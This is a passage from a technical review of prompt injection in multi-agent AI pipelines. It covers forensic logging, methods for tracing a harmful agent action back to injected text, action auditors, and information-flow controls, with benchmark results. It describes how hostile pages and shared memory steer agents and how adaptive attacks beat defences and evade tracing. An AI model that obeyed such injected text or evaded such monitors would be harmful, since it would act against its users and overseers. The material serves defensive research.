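Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when an investigator sees only outputs. With complete records, their best method without reruns found the right step in 30 per cent of cases. This fell to 19 per cent without the agents' inputs, and to 17 per cent when the description of the system was also removed. Accuracy at identifying the right agent fell less, from 66 to 54 per cent. The method was given the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have.

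Zhu and Pu removed one type of information at a time from the log. Without the content of the component's decision, no model found the origin. Without the records that linked each reference to its object, accuracy fell by 19 to 80 percentage points. The component's identity mattered most in combination with the decision and the links. When a reduced log contained these and the final check but no identities, accuracy was 6 to 62 per cent, and adding identities raised it to between 86 and 100 per cent. Four of the five models did at least as well without the detailed tool inputs and state changes, perhaps because these drew attention to later steps.

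For a pipeline like the company's, these results and the earlier cases suggest keeping:

- the full context each model had when it acted, including its system prompt and the tools available to it;
- each decision, with the complete inputs to any tool call;
- the agent and run that wrote each memory entry, and the records that agent had read;
- a table linking any labels the agents use to the records they stand for;
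- the change history of stored documents, since an attacker may edit them outside the pipeline.

### Obstacles that better records would not remove

With these records, an investigator could follow links instead of searching for matching words, which would largely solve the problem of the broken trail behind a summary. Different histories would also be easier to tell apart, as they were for the best models in Zhu and Pu's tests. The remaining gaps would mostly be between organisations. A hotel cannot log what a travel agency's agent has read, but the two companies could agree to keep such records and share them after an incident.

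Because ordinary work depends on outside text, even a perfect log may not identify the compromised stage. It could show that a web page determined the recipient of B's email, but not whether the page was allowed to, which depends on a rule someone must already have set. A compromised run could also look normal because the fact that would expose it may lie outside the pipeline. In the refund case, only the payment processor could confirm whether the earlier refund had bounced.

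Errors would still occur without an attacker, and even repeated runs can't settle whether B would have sent a particular email anyway. A text log also doesn't record how the model turned its context into a decision. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues accept this limit by defining their task as tracing an action through the visible history, as distinct from finding its causes inside the model.

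## Methods for tracing a harmful action back to its source

Suppose the company did keep full records, and its investigators have the entire context agent B had when it sent the harmful email. They still need to find which of perhaps hundreds of passages led to the email, and how that passage got into the context. Some methods score or search the text in a single context, while others follow a run from step to step. All of them need a starting point, usually a harmful action or output that someone has already noticed.

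### Scoring the passages in a context

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Investigators can keep the recorded output fixed, change which passages the model sees, and measure how the output's probability changes. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compared several ways to turn these changes into a score. Let v(R) be the probability of the recorded output when the model sees only the passages in R. For a passage T:

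- the single-passage score is v(T);
- the leave-one-out score is v(all passages) − v(all passages except T);
- the Shapley value is the average increase in v when T joins the passages already present, taken over every order in which the passages could arrive.

Suppose B's context holds two hostile passages among many harmless ones. In one case either hostile passage is enough to produce the email, and in the other B sends it only if both are present. Each hostile passage then gets these scores:

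| | Single-passage | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The email needs both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out, the simple counterfactual test, removes one passage at a time, so it misses both passages when either alone is enough to cause the harmful action. Scoring each passage on its own misses them when the action requires both. The Shapley value identifies both passages in either case and divides the responsibility equally between them.

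Shapley values are slow to compute, however. Even an estimate from 20 random orders took over an hour per output when the context was a long story. To save time, TracLLM splits the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, and halves those. It repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage. With 200 passages, it would start with eight groups of 25 and finish in six rounds. It also averages only the largest fifth of each group's increases, because a passage that works only in combination with another adds nothing in many of the orders. The final score is the highest of the three kinds.

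Wang and colleagues proved that this search finds every responsible passage if it uses exact Shapley values and returns at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. The proof covers cases where any one responsible passage is enough to produce the output and cases where all of them are needed. It doesn't cover mixtures, such as one page that is enough alone and two others that work only together. The working version estimates the Shapley values from a sample of passage orders, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

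Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the model's attention weights instead. These are the weights in the sum by which a model combines earlier positions in its context. For each token in a passage, AttnTrace averages the weight that the output's tokens gave it, across all the model's layers. If a₁ to a₅ are the five highest averages in the passage, then

score = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) ÷ 5.

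AttnTrace uses only the few tokens in which attention tends to collect, such as full stops, because the rest mostly add noise. Attention also spreads out when several passages favour the same output. If the model represents m tokens identically, each can receive at most 1/m of the attention. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each with 40 per cent of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

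Both teams tested their methods on long documents into which they had inserted the same instruction five times. Precision is the share of returned passages that were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile passages that the method returned. The ranges cover three sets of documents.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 |
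| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 |

Leave-one-out performed poorly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in place. The other two methods had close to the highest recall possible, since they returned exactly five passages and an inserted instruction sometimes spanned two.

AttnTrace needs access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide, but running it on a substitute model seems to work. When a small Llama model analysed GPT-5's answers, AttnTrace found 92 per cent of the hostile passages. Asking a model to cite its own sources takes much less computation but is less reliable. On one set of questions with planted false facts, GPT-4o cited 88 per cent of the hostile passages, but only 50 per cent when those passages also contained instructions about citation.

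Neither score shows that a passage is hostile. Both methods return their top five passages even if the context contains no attack, and an accurate passage can contribute as much as a false one. Each run also covers only one context. For agent B's email, a perfect run would identify the note in the shared memory. Investigators would then have to run the method again on agent A's context, with the note as the output, to trace it to the web page. If each run had a 90 per cent chance of naming the right passage, the chance that both did would be about 81 per cent.

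### Locating the injected text itself

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the injected text directly. The method needs data already known to be contaminated and a detector, which is a separate model trained to recognise injected instructions. It doesn't need the harmful output or the model that produced it.

PromptLocate first cuts the data into segments wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different meanings, judged by their vectors. Checking each segment separately would work poorly, because an instruction may run across several segments and none may look suspicious alone. In one test, a leading detector missed 81 per cent of contaminated segments, and still missed 63 per cent after the researchers retrained it on fragments.

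PromptLocate checks segments in groups. Suppose there are ten product reviews, and the detector clears the first three together but flags the first four. PromptLocate marks the fourth review, sets it aside and tests the other nine, repeating this until the detector clears the remaining reviews. A binary search finds each review to mark in about four checks.

Detectors often miss the material that an injected instruction refers to, such as a false complaint for the model to repeat. PromptLocate looks for this material after each marked segment by calculating

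inconsistency = log P(later text | earlier clean text) − log P(later text | earlier clean text and suspect text).

A positive result means that the suspect text makes what follows less likely, which suggests that it doesn't belong there.

To simulate an investigation, Jia and colleagues took 30 products from Amazon and gave each one seven genuine reviews and three hostile ones, with a single injected prompt spread across the three. They tried to identify the hostile reviews, and through them the accounts that had posted them. The reviews were already separate, so the researchers skipped the step of cutting the text into segments.

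| Method | Genuine reviews flagged (handwritten attack) | Hostile reviews missed (handwritten attack) | Genuine reviews flagged (optimised attack) | Hostile reviews missed (optimised attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector on each review | 60% | 69% | 19% | 82% |
| Retrained detector on each review | 44% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| PromptLocate | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

The group search accounts for most of the difference, since the second and third rows use the same detector. Each attack had 90 hostile reviews, and PromptLocate missed about two in one case and about four in the other.

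Finding a hostile review does not show that it did any harm. The handwritten attack put the intended complaint into the summary for only 30 per cent of the products, and the optimised one for 57 per cent. In the other cases the reviews were equally hostile, and a service might well want to ban the people who wrote them, but they did not produce the result the attacker wanted.

PromptLocate can also fail to find text that did cause harm. Jia and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to detect plain misinformation, which contains no instruction. The false claim in the refund case may have been of this kind. PromptLocate also struggles with long contexts. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the long documents from their AttnTrace tests, about 93 per cent of the tokens it returned on one set were harmless. They suggest this is because its detector was not trained on long texts. They also found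 that other detectors worked much better on long documents if AttnTrace first narrowed the text to three passages. With this step, one detector went from flagging every clean document to flagging 6 per cent of them, although it then missed up to 21 per cent of attacks.

### Removing text and running again

Once investigators have a suspected source, they can remove it and see whether the harm recurs. Wang and colleagues did this with the passages that TracLLM returned. Injected instructions had produced the attacker's answer in 77 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the documents. Removing the passages reduced this to at most 3 per cent.

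The result was less clear when the same test used planted false facts. On one set of questions, removal reduced how often the model gave the attacker's answer from 68 to 19 per cent. But the model gave that wrong answer 17 per cent of the time without any attack, so nearly all of what remained was ordinary error. Without that baseline, an investigator could easily have kept looking for more hostile text.

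If an attacker has planted more passages than TracLLM returns, the method can remove the first five, check whether the output has changed, and search again if it hasn't. With ten planted instructions, this took an average of 2.1 rounds and found 80 per cent of the hostile passages. The search stops when the output changes, so some hostile text can remain in the document.

Agents are harder to rerun than a model that answers one question. A second run of agent B could send a second email, so investigators need simulated tools. If B then takes a different path, it may request information that the original log doesn't contain. Investigators can avoid both problems by replaying only the final decision, using the recorded context without the suspect text. However, the agent may already have restated that text in its own words, as it did in the refund case. If investigators deleted only the tool's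 response there, the agent's message about the bounced refund would remain, and the agent might well pay again. They would then wrongly conclude that the response didn't cause the payment. Instead, they have to remove every later message that depends on the suspect text, or restart the run from the entry point.

Removing one step at a time, known as leave-one-out, is also a slow way to find the source of a harmful action. In tests by Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues on recorded agent runs, the method needed about 41 model evaluations per action. It ranked the right step first for only 32 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on which small model did the scoring.

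### Following recorded dependencies

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins often graph which programs wrote each file and which later read it, then trace backwards from the damage. The same method works for agents. Each tool call and each object, such as an email or a file, becomes a point in the graph. A data dependency links two calls if one used a value that the other returned. A control dependency links them if the result of one decided whether the other ran. Investigators start at the harmful call and follow the links back until they reach something that came from outside.

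Tracing a value back through the pipeline works best when the attack depends on an exact value, such as an email address. If agent B sent an email to a stranger's address, and that address appeared earlier in agent A's note and before that on a web page, the trace leads back to the page. It also shows which components passed the address on.

A trace of data dependencies stops at any call that takes no input. In the example from Yao and colleagues, a web page led an agent to register an attacker's access key. The commands to read the user's email and clear the agent's memory have no parameters, so no recorded value connects them to the other commands, and a graph of data dependencies would leave them out.

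The refund case shows another weakness of tracing values with a graph. The order number, amount and payee for the third refund all matched genuine records, so a graph could trace every value in the request to a legitimate source. The attacker supplied the reason for paying, which wasn't in the request.

Investigators could instead assume that each call depends on everything in the model's context at the time. The resulting dependency graph would always include the attack, but it would connect nearly everything to everything else. A useful graph has to leave out some possible influences, so a person or a model has to judge which ones mattered.

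### Comparing actions with what the user authorised

AgentTracer, which Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, connects an agent's steps by their purpose. It starts from a harmful call that someone has already identified, such as deleting a file. It searches the log for matching calls, newest first, and extracts the part of the log between each match and the preceding user request.

AgentTracer builds an execution graph from this stretch. One node represents the user's request, and the others represent objects that successful tool calls brought in or changed. To draw the links, a language model reads the reasoning that the agent recorded before each call and notes what the agent was relying on, what it meant to do and what it expected to get. AgentTracer keeps a link only if the log shows that the agent then made the call. This can connect the command that cleared the memory to the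 hostile page, even though the command has no parameters, if the agent's reasoning reveals the connection.

AgentTracer also works out what the user authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the total in a payroll file and, if it exceeds $1 million, send a summary to a named auditor. The request doesn't mention finding or opening the file, but the agent can't do the job otherwise. A knowledge base covering 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending, supplies these supporting steps. AgentTracer then makes three checks on each call:

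- Action: is the operation part of the task or a permitted supporting step? Deleting the file would fail.
- Target: is the object or recipient within the scope of the request? Sending the summary to a different address would fail.
- Constraint: does the call respect the user's conditions? Sending the summary when the total is only $800,000 would fail.

A call doesn't fit the task if it fails any of the three tests for every part of the task. Users can also delegate some choices to a document. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the file may set the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks.

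Finally, AgentTracer follows the links that failed a check backwards from the harmful call. If the path starts at external content, AgentTracer reports an injection, identifies that content as the source and gives the log line where it entered the context. If the path starts anywhere else, AgentTracer treats the harmful call as a possible misunderstanding or error by the agent.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 300 logs of successful attacks from each of two datasets. They hid the logs among five months of records of normal work in Codex, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

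| Result | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the attack as an injection | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Found the exact entry point | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of attack steps recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Share of returned steps that belonged to the attack | 91.1% | 96.0% |

They also compared AgentTracer with other methods on 100 attacks, using the same language model for every method that needed one. Where the original software was incomplete or unavailable, they rebuilt it from its published description, so some of these methods may do better in their original form.

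| Method | Approach | Exact entry point | Attack steps recovered | Returned steps that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | Removing or replacing text | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| ARGUS | Removing or replacing text | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Agent-BOM | Dependency graph | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| AgentArmor | Dependency graph | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | General agent reading the log | 70% | 46% | 51% |
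| AgentTracer | Comparison with the user's request | 94% | 88% | 93% |

AgentArmor recovered more of each attack than AgentTracer did, but nearly half of the steps it returned were not part of the attack. A company that wants to undo all the damage might still prefer AgentArmor, since a person can discard irrelevant steps but can't review steps the method missed. AgentTracer was clearly better at finding the entry point.

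The results hold only if someone has already identified the harmful call, the attacker has not altered the log, and the harm comes from a tool call. The last condition would exclude EchoLeak, where data left through the displayed answer.

The investigator must also be able to read the agent's reasoning. When the researchers linked calls only by their order in time, as one without reasoning records might have to, accuracy in identifying entry points fell from 91 to 74 per cent, and the share of attack steps recovered fell from 90 to 59 per cent. Recorded reasoning can also omit what influenced the agent, as in the banking run described earlier.

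Every harmful call in the main tests came from a successful attack, so the tests don't show how often AgentTracer would attribute an ordinary mistake to an injection. In a separate test on 100 runs without attacks, AgentTracer marked 38 of 394 links between steps as outside the user's request. Thirteen were false alarms, but in the other 25 the agent had departed from its task. The researchers didn't trace these departures to their sources. If one had followed from a harmless web page, AgentTracer's rule would have reported the page as an injection.

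AgentTracer could also follow an attack from one session to another. If the backward path starts at a stored memory, it can search older logs for the call that wrote the memory, build a graph of that session and join the two graphs. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 cases reproduced from Xie and colleagues' benchmark and found the right entry point in more than 85 per cent of them. They consider the sample too small and narrow for a general conclusion, and left the test out of their formal results. This test is the more relevant one for the two-agent pipeline, because the path back from B's email leads first to the shared memory. Investigators would need the logs of both agents and a record of which call wrote the note.

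### Asking about one aspect of an action

An action can have several origins, as the airline cancellation did, so Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues let the investigator ask a question in ordinary language, such as which step first supplied a certain address. The answer should be the earliest step that "commits the agent to the target action" on the point in question, followed by the steps that carried that commitment forward. For an injection, the earliest step will usually be the one that brought in the hostile text.

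Their method uses three small open models with two to three billion parameters, so it doesn't need access to the model that acted. Each small model reads the history and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question. The method then measures how strongly each token affects the model's preference between the two (its sensitivity, a) and how closely the token's meaning matches the question (its relevance, r). The token's weight is

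w = a × exp(r ÷ τ),

where τ is a constant that sets how much relevance counts. Adding up the weights in each step, with an adjustment for length, ranks the steps. The three models agreed on the top step for 38 per cent of questions and were right in 77 per cent of those. When they disagreed, a slightly larger model chose among their leading candidates.

The researchers tested this method on 1,041 questions about simulated agent runs and compared it with simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the larger models they tried.

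| Type of question | Small models combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How an earlier failure led to the action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the questions about unsafe actions, which are the most relevant to prompt injection because they came from AgentDojo. The small models are faster, at about 7 seconds per question instead of 14, and a company can run them without sending its logs to another firm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so a current one would probably do even better.

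The small models did poorly at tracing values to their origin, which matters for pipelines. In 73 per cent of these errors, they chose a step that reused the value instead of the step that introduced it. In one run, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it to update another order before changing the customer's account. The method identified the update to the other order as the postcode's source. A similar error in the two-agent pipeline would trace an address from a web page only as far as agent B's reading of the memory.

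Reviewers questioned the step marked as the source in 17.6 per cent of the benchmark's cases, always because another step was also plausible. They then agreed on one answer for each case. The method's overall lead over Claude remained when the researchers excluded these cases.

### Which meaning of "where control was lost" each method answers

| Method | Meaning it answers | What investigators need |
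|---|---|---|
| TracLLM and AttnTrace | First reading, if the original text is in the context they examine; otherwise they return a stored or relayed copy | The harmful output and the full context behind it |
| PromptLocate | First reading, narrowed to the hostile words | Data they know to be contaminated |
| Removing text and rerunning | None alone; it tests whether a suspected text mattered | A suspect and a safe copy of the system |
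| Dependency graphs | First reading, and first storage or passing on, where recorded links survive | Complete inputs and outputs for each step |
| AgentTracer | First reading and first unauthorised decision | A known harmful call, readable reasoning and trusted logs |
| Query-conditioned attribution | First reading, or the origin of a particular rule or value | The action, its history and a precise question |

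None of these methods identifies the last point where a check could have stopped the action. AgentTracer can sometimes lead investigators from the harmful effect they start with to an earlier one, for example from the cleared memory back to the attacker's access key.

AttnTrace and PromptLocate both report tests against attackers who knew how the methods worked. For AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues optimised hostile text to draw little attention from the model while still producing the attacker's answer, and AttnTrace ranked that text first in every successful attack. When an attack spread its text over four passages, however, AttnTrace found only 77 to 87 per cent of them. Eight attacks designed with knowledge of PromptLocate had little effect once the text it found was removed. These are good results, but the same researchers designed both the methods and the attacks. StruQ also did well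 at first, but not against later attacks by other researchers. The published tests of AgentTracer and query-conditioned attribution include no attacker who tries to avoid being traced.

None of the five papers reports tracing a real attack whose source was unknown. Wang and colleagues applied TracLLM to a public mistake in which Google's AI search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza, and traced the advice to a joke on Reddit. AttnTrace's developers tested it on a real research paper that they chose because they knew it contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers. GPT-4o-mini's review of the paper recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace gave its highest score to the passage with the instruction. The search covered more than 18,000 words and took 36 seconds.

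## Checking actions before they take effect and limiting what untrusted text can decide

If the mail tool had refused to send agent B's harmful email, the company would have had no damage to trace. Tracing where control was lost comes too late for the victim, and every harmful email in the two-agent pipeline has to pass through the mail tool, so there is some case for relying on a check there instead. But the check has to distinguish a harmful email from the ones B regularly sends, and both contain text that began on a stranger's web page.

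The two main defenses are to have an auditor examine each action just before it takes effect and to limit in advance what untrusted text can decide. Both depend on answering the investigator's question, where the text behind an action came from, before the action takes effect.

### Why defenders look beyond the text

Older defences train models to ignore injected text or try to filter it out. According to Narisetty and colleagues, researchers in 2025 overcame twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

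*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences for a small open model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best adaptive one 41.8 per cent. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. Newer models are still vulnerable. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget.

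Checks outside the model have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to test nine defences meant to protect embedded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. That was a favourable case, though, because a program can search a reply for a known secret. Checking an agent's actions takes more judgement, because no fixed string identifies an unauthorised email.

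### Auditing each pending action

Liu, Han and colleagues propose checking an agent at each boundary action, a fully specified message or tool call that has not yet taken effect. A message or call counts if it could change another system, send information to someone, alter something that remains after the run, or deliver a result. In the two-agent pipeline, A's write to memory and B's email are boundary actions, but A's reading of the web page is not, because reading alone doesn't count. Answers to the user also count, which matters because the data stolen in EchoLeak left through a displayed answer.

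The auditor sees the agent's starting instructions, the recorded history and the pending action, and answers "pass" or "block". The benchmark pairs 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex with clean runs of the same tasks, which gives 3,112 decisions. The right answer is "block" in 1,140 of them, where the injected text caused the proposed effect and that effect achieves or advances the attacker's goal. The attacked runs also contain 471 harmless actions, so an auditor that blocked everything in an attacked run would get those wrong.

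Liu and colleagues' own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), uses an ordinary language model with no extra training. It splits the pending action into parts, such as the operation, the recipient, the amount and any claims in the text. For each part, the model identifies which earlier text supplied the value and which text led the agent to choose it. PAA treats the system prompt and the user's request as beyond an attacker's reach, and all other text as within it. Leaving aside some special cases, it blocks an action if, for at least one part,

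source within reach **and** use not justified by the task **and** material effect **and** (unauthorised steering **or** conflict with other evidence).

Ordinary code confirms that the passages the model quotes are really in the record. The judgements about justification, effect and conflict remain the model's.

Suppose B is about to send an email to a new address that came from A's note. The prices in the email also came from the note, but reporting prices is B's job. Nothing in the user's request allows the recipient to be set by a note, so PAA should block the email. It can do so without knowing which page A read, because it treats anything in memory as something an attacker could have influenced. The defender's argument is right to that extent.

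Blocking every action that reachable text has influenced would be too broad to be useful. When Liu and colleagues reduced the rule to this test, it stopped 84 to 100 per cent of harmless actions.

They compared PAA with an earlier auditor, *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026). ARGUS keeps a graph of what the agent read and did, and labels each passage as benign or anomalous. Before an action that changes something, it traces each of the action's inputs back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages are anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign ones alone would justify the same input. It also checks the action against limits drawn from the user's request.

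| Auditor and the model behind it | Claude Code: attack actions caught | Claude Code: harmless actions blocked | Codex: attack actions caught | Codex: harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
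| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5, tool calls only | 86.9% | 7.0% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5, tool calls only | 75.4% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |

The first two rows understate how well ARGUS catches attacks. It gives no verdict on final messages, nearly a third of the benchmark, and the scoring counts each missing verdict as a pass. On tool calls alone, it caught more than three-quarters of the attack actions. Its larger problem is that it blocked almost half of the harmless tool calls in the Claude Code runs. PAA's performance depends heavily on the model it uses, and with GPT-5.5 it blocked more than a fifth of harmless actions in those runs.

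ARGUS did much better in its developers' own tests. On 320 attacks against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent. The agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell only from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent, and ARGUS blocked something in 7.5 per cent of those tasks. Liu and colleagues used longer workflows, kept only attacks that had worked, and had to adapt ARGUS to their format. Each method did better on the benchmark its own developers built, so an independent comparison would be useful. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the simpler alternative of asking the same model once whether the action should go ahead, so it's unclear how much PAA's elaborate procedure adds.

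An auditor doesn't have to catch every attack action if an attack needs several. Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions to see where PAA would first have blocked an action. With Claude Sonnet 5, the first action it blocked was an attack action in about 88 per cent of attacked runs, usually at the first opportunity. PAA also interrupted 5 to 7 per cent of the clean runs that contained an action it could interrupt, and withheld the finished result in 8 to 14 per cent of clean runs. These estimates come from recordings, so they don't show what the agents would have done after a block.

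PAA was weakest on code review, where it caught between 33 and 78 per cent of attack actions, depending on the set-up. In more than half of the misses, it misjudged whether the injected text had a material effect. In about a third, it failed to trace the effect back to its source, typically because it did not connect the final message to a compromised report the agent had already written. An auditor at agent B could likewise fail to trace an effect back through A's note.

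### Rare attacks and false alarms

Nearly 44 per cent of the Claude Code decisions in the benchmark were attack actions, so 92 per cent of PAA's blocks there were correct. In ordinary use, attacks should be far rarer. If p is the share of actions that advance an attack, r the share of those that the auditor catches and f the share of harmless actions that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

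If one action in 1,000 advances an attack, 100,000 actions include 100 attack actions and 99,900 others. With r = 86.1 per cent and f = 6.0 per cent, PAA blocks about 86 of the attack actions and 5,994 of the others.

| Attack actions | Correct blocks per 100,000 actions | False blocks per 100,000 actions | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 861 | 5,940 | 12.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86 | 5,994 | 1.4% |
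| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 5,999 | 0.1% |

If one in 1,000 actions is an attack, a person reviewing the blocks would see about 70 false alarms for each real attack. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. A company's actual rate could be higher or lower than 6 per cent, because the benchmark's harmless actions come from a limited set of tasks and many occur in runs under attack. But no plausible adjustment for these differences would make most blocks correct when attacks are this rare.

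Whether that matters depends on what happens after the auditor blocks an action. If the agent stops, the auditor will disrupt ordinary work more than most attackers would. If a person has to approve each blocked action, they may soon approve everything without reading it. Letting the agent try again is less disruptive.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. At each step, the agent also predicts which one to three tools it might use next. If it then proposes a tool outside that list, ActGuard looks for a passage that could explain the change. It hides one passage at a time and calculates

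score = fall in log P(proposed tool) − fall in log P(expected tool).

A positive score means the passage favoured the proposed tool over the expected one. This scoring is a form of leave-one-out, which misses duplicated text, so ActGuard first groups nearly identical passages. It also searches earlier tool results for the action's inputs, such as an address, because an attacker may change the recipient without changing the tool. A second model, the verifier, reads the suspicious passages. If it confirms an injection, ActGuard masks those passages and the agent chooses its action again.

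Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in which some outside instructions are legitimate.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% | 54 |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.2% | 1.4% | 118 |
| DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan | 19.1% | 3.6% | 237 |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 212 |
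| ActGuard | 47.5% | 2.1% | 106 |

ActGuard let the agent complete more tasks under attack than with no defence, because masking the injection allowed the agent to return to its task. Without the search for inputs, attack success on one part of the benchmark rose from 3.0 to 24.5 per cent. About one in eight passages that the verifier flagged as malicious was harmless, and that share would rise in ordinary use for the reason just given. Still, masking a harmless passage is usually less disruptive than blocking the whole action.

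ActGuard stops harmful actions by finding the text behind them, so using it still involves locating where control was lost. This is similar to tracing an attack afterward, but there is less time because the check must finish before the action takes effect.

### Lowering the agent's privileges

David C recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards, which use ordinary rules with no language model to limit what a system can do. The simplest rule lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. Narisetty and colleagues relate such safeguards to Biba's integrity model, a classical computer security scheme. In that model, a component that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no component may write to anything above its own level.

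In the two-agent pipeline, A drops to a stranger's trust level when it reads the web page. It can no longer write to a trusted memory, so the system has to store its note as untrusted. B drops to the same level when it reads the note, so the mail tool refuses B's request. The rule works even though B can't tell where the note came from, as long as the memory keeps the note's untrusted label. But it also prevents B from ever sending its report, since every report draws on web pages.

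*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES, a design from Microsoft, by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo's tasks with no attacks. The test gives an idea of how much ordinary work the privilege rule would prevent, because one version of the agent followed a rule close to it, losing the use of consequential tools once it had read anything untrusted.

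| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Loses tools after reading untrusted text | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Task completion fell by more than half in three of the four settings. Travel was the exception because the researchers allowed many of its tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. However, no attack in the benchmark achieved anything the rules forbade.

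### Keeping labels from spreading

FIDES uses information-flow control, in which every piece of data has labels for how far to trust it and who may read it. Data made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, a summary of one trusted page and one untrusted page is untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one source, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read the result. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

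A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so after one untrusted sentence, everything the model writes has to be labelled untrusted. FIDES limits this spread by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. When B reads the memory, its planner gets only a placeholder for A's note. The planner can still decide to email the note to the usual recipients, because that decision doesn't depend on what the note says. If the note has to be turned into a report, an isolated model with no tools can write it, and the result is hidden behind another placeholder. The policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body of the email.

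Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the text contains. For example, B might send a report only if a competitor has changed its prices. FIDES allows the isolated model to answer such a question with a yes or no. A hostile page could make the answer wrong, but one bit can't hold an address or a new instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

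The remaining loss in task completion depends on how often the agent must use the content of untrusted text to choose its next step. By the researchers' count, 5 per cent of the office tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks required this. FIDES is designed to refuse when a user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures came from model errors, such as confusing one placeholder with another, and these were less common with OpenAI's o1 than with GPT-4o.

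Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to such designs. It compares a restricted agent that never asks for help with an unrestricted one that, in many real products, has to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks completed without any approval. On o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent.

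Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, reached 59.1 per cent. It shows the agent which labels and policies apply, so the agent can plan around them. It also lets the user endorse a piece of text once, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 per cent). On a benchmark of simple web tasks, such as upvoting a post, it needed no approvals and blocked every attack, because nothing on the page had to influence the next step.

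Endorsement shifts some of the risk to the user. Once the user approves an email, everything in it counts as trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests wear users down until they approve without thinking, and leave the design of clearer approval screens to later work.

### Fixing the plan before reading

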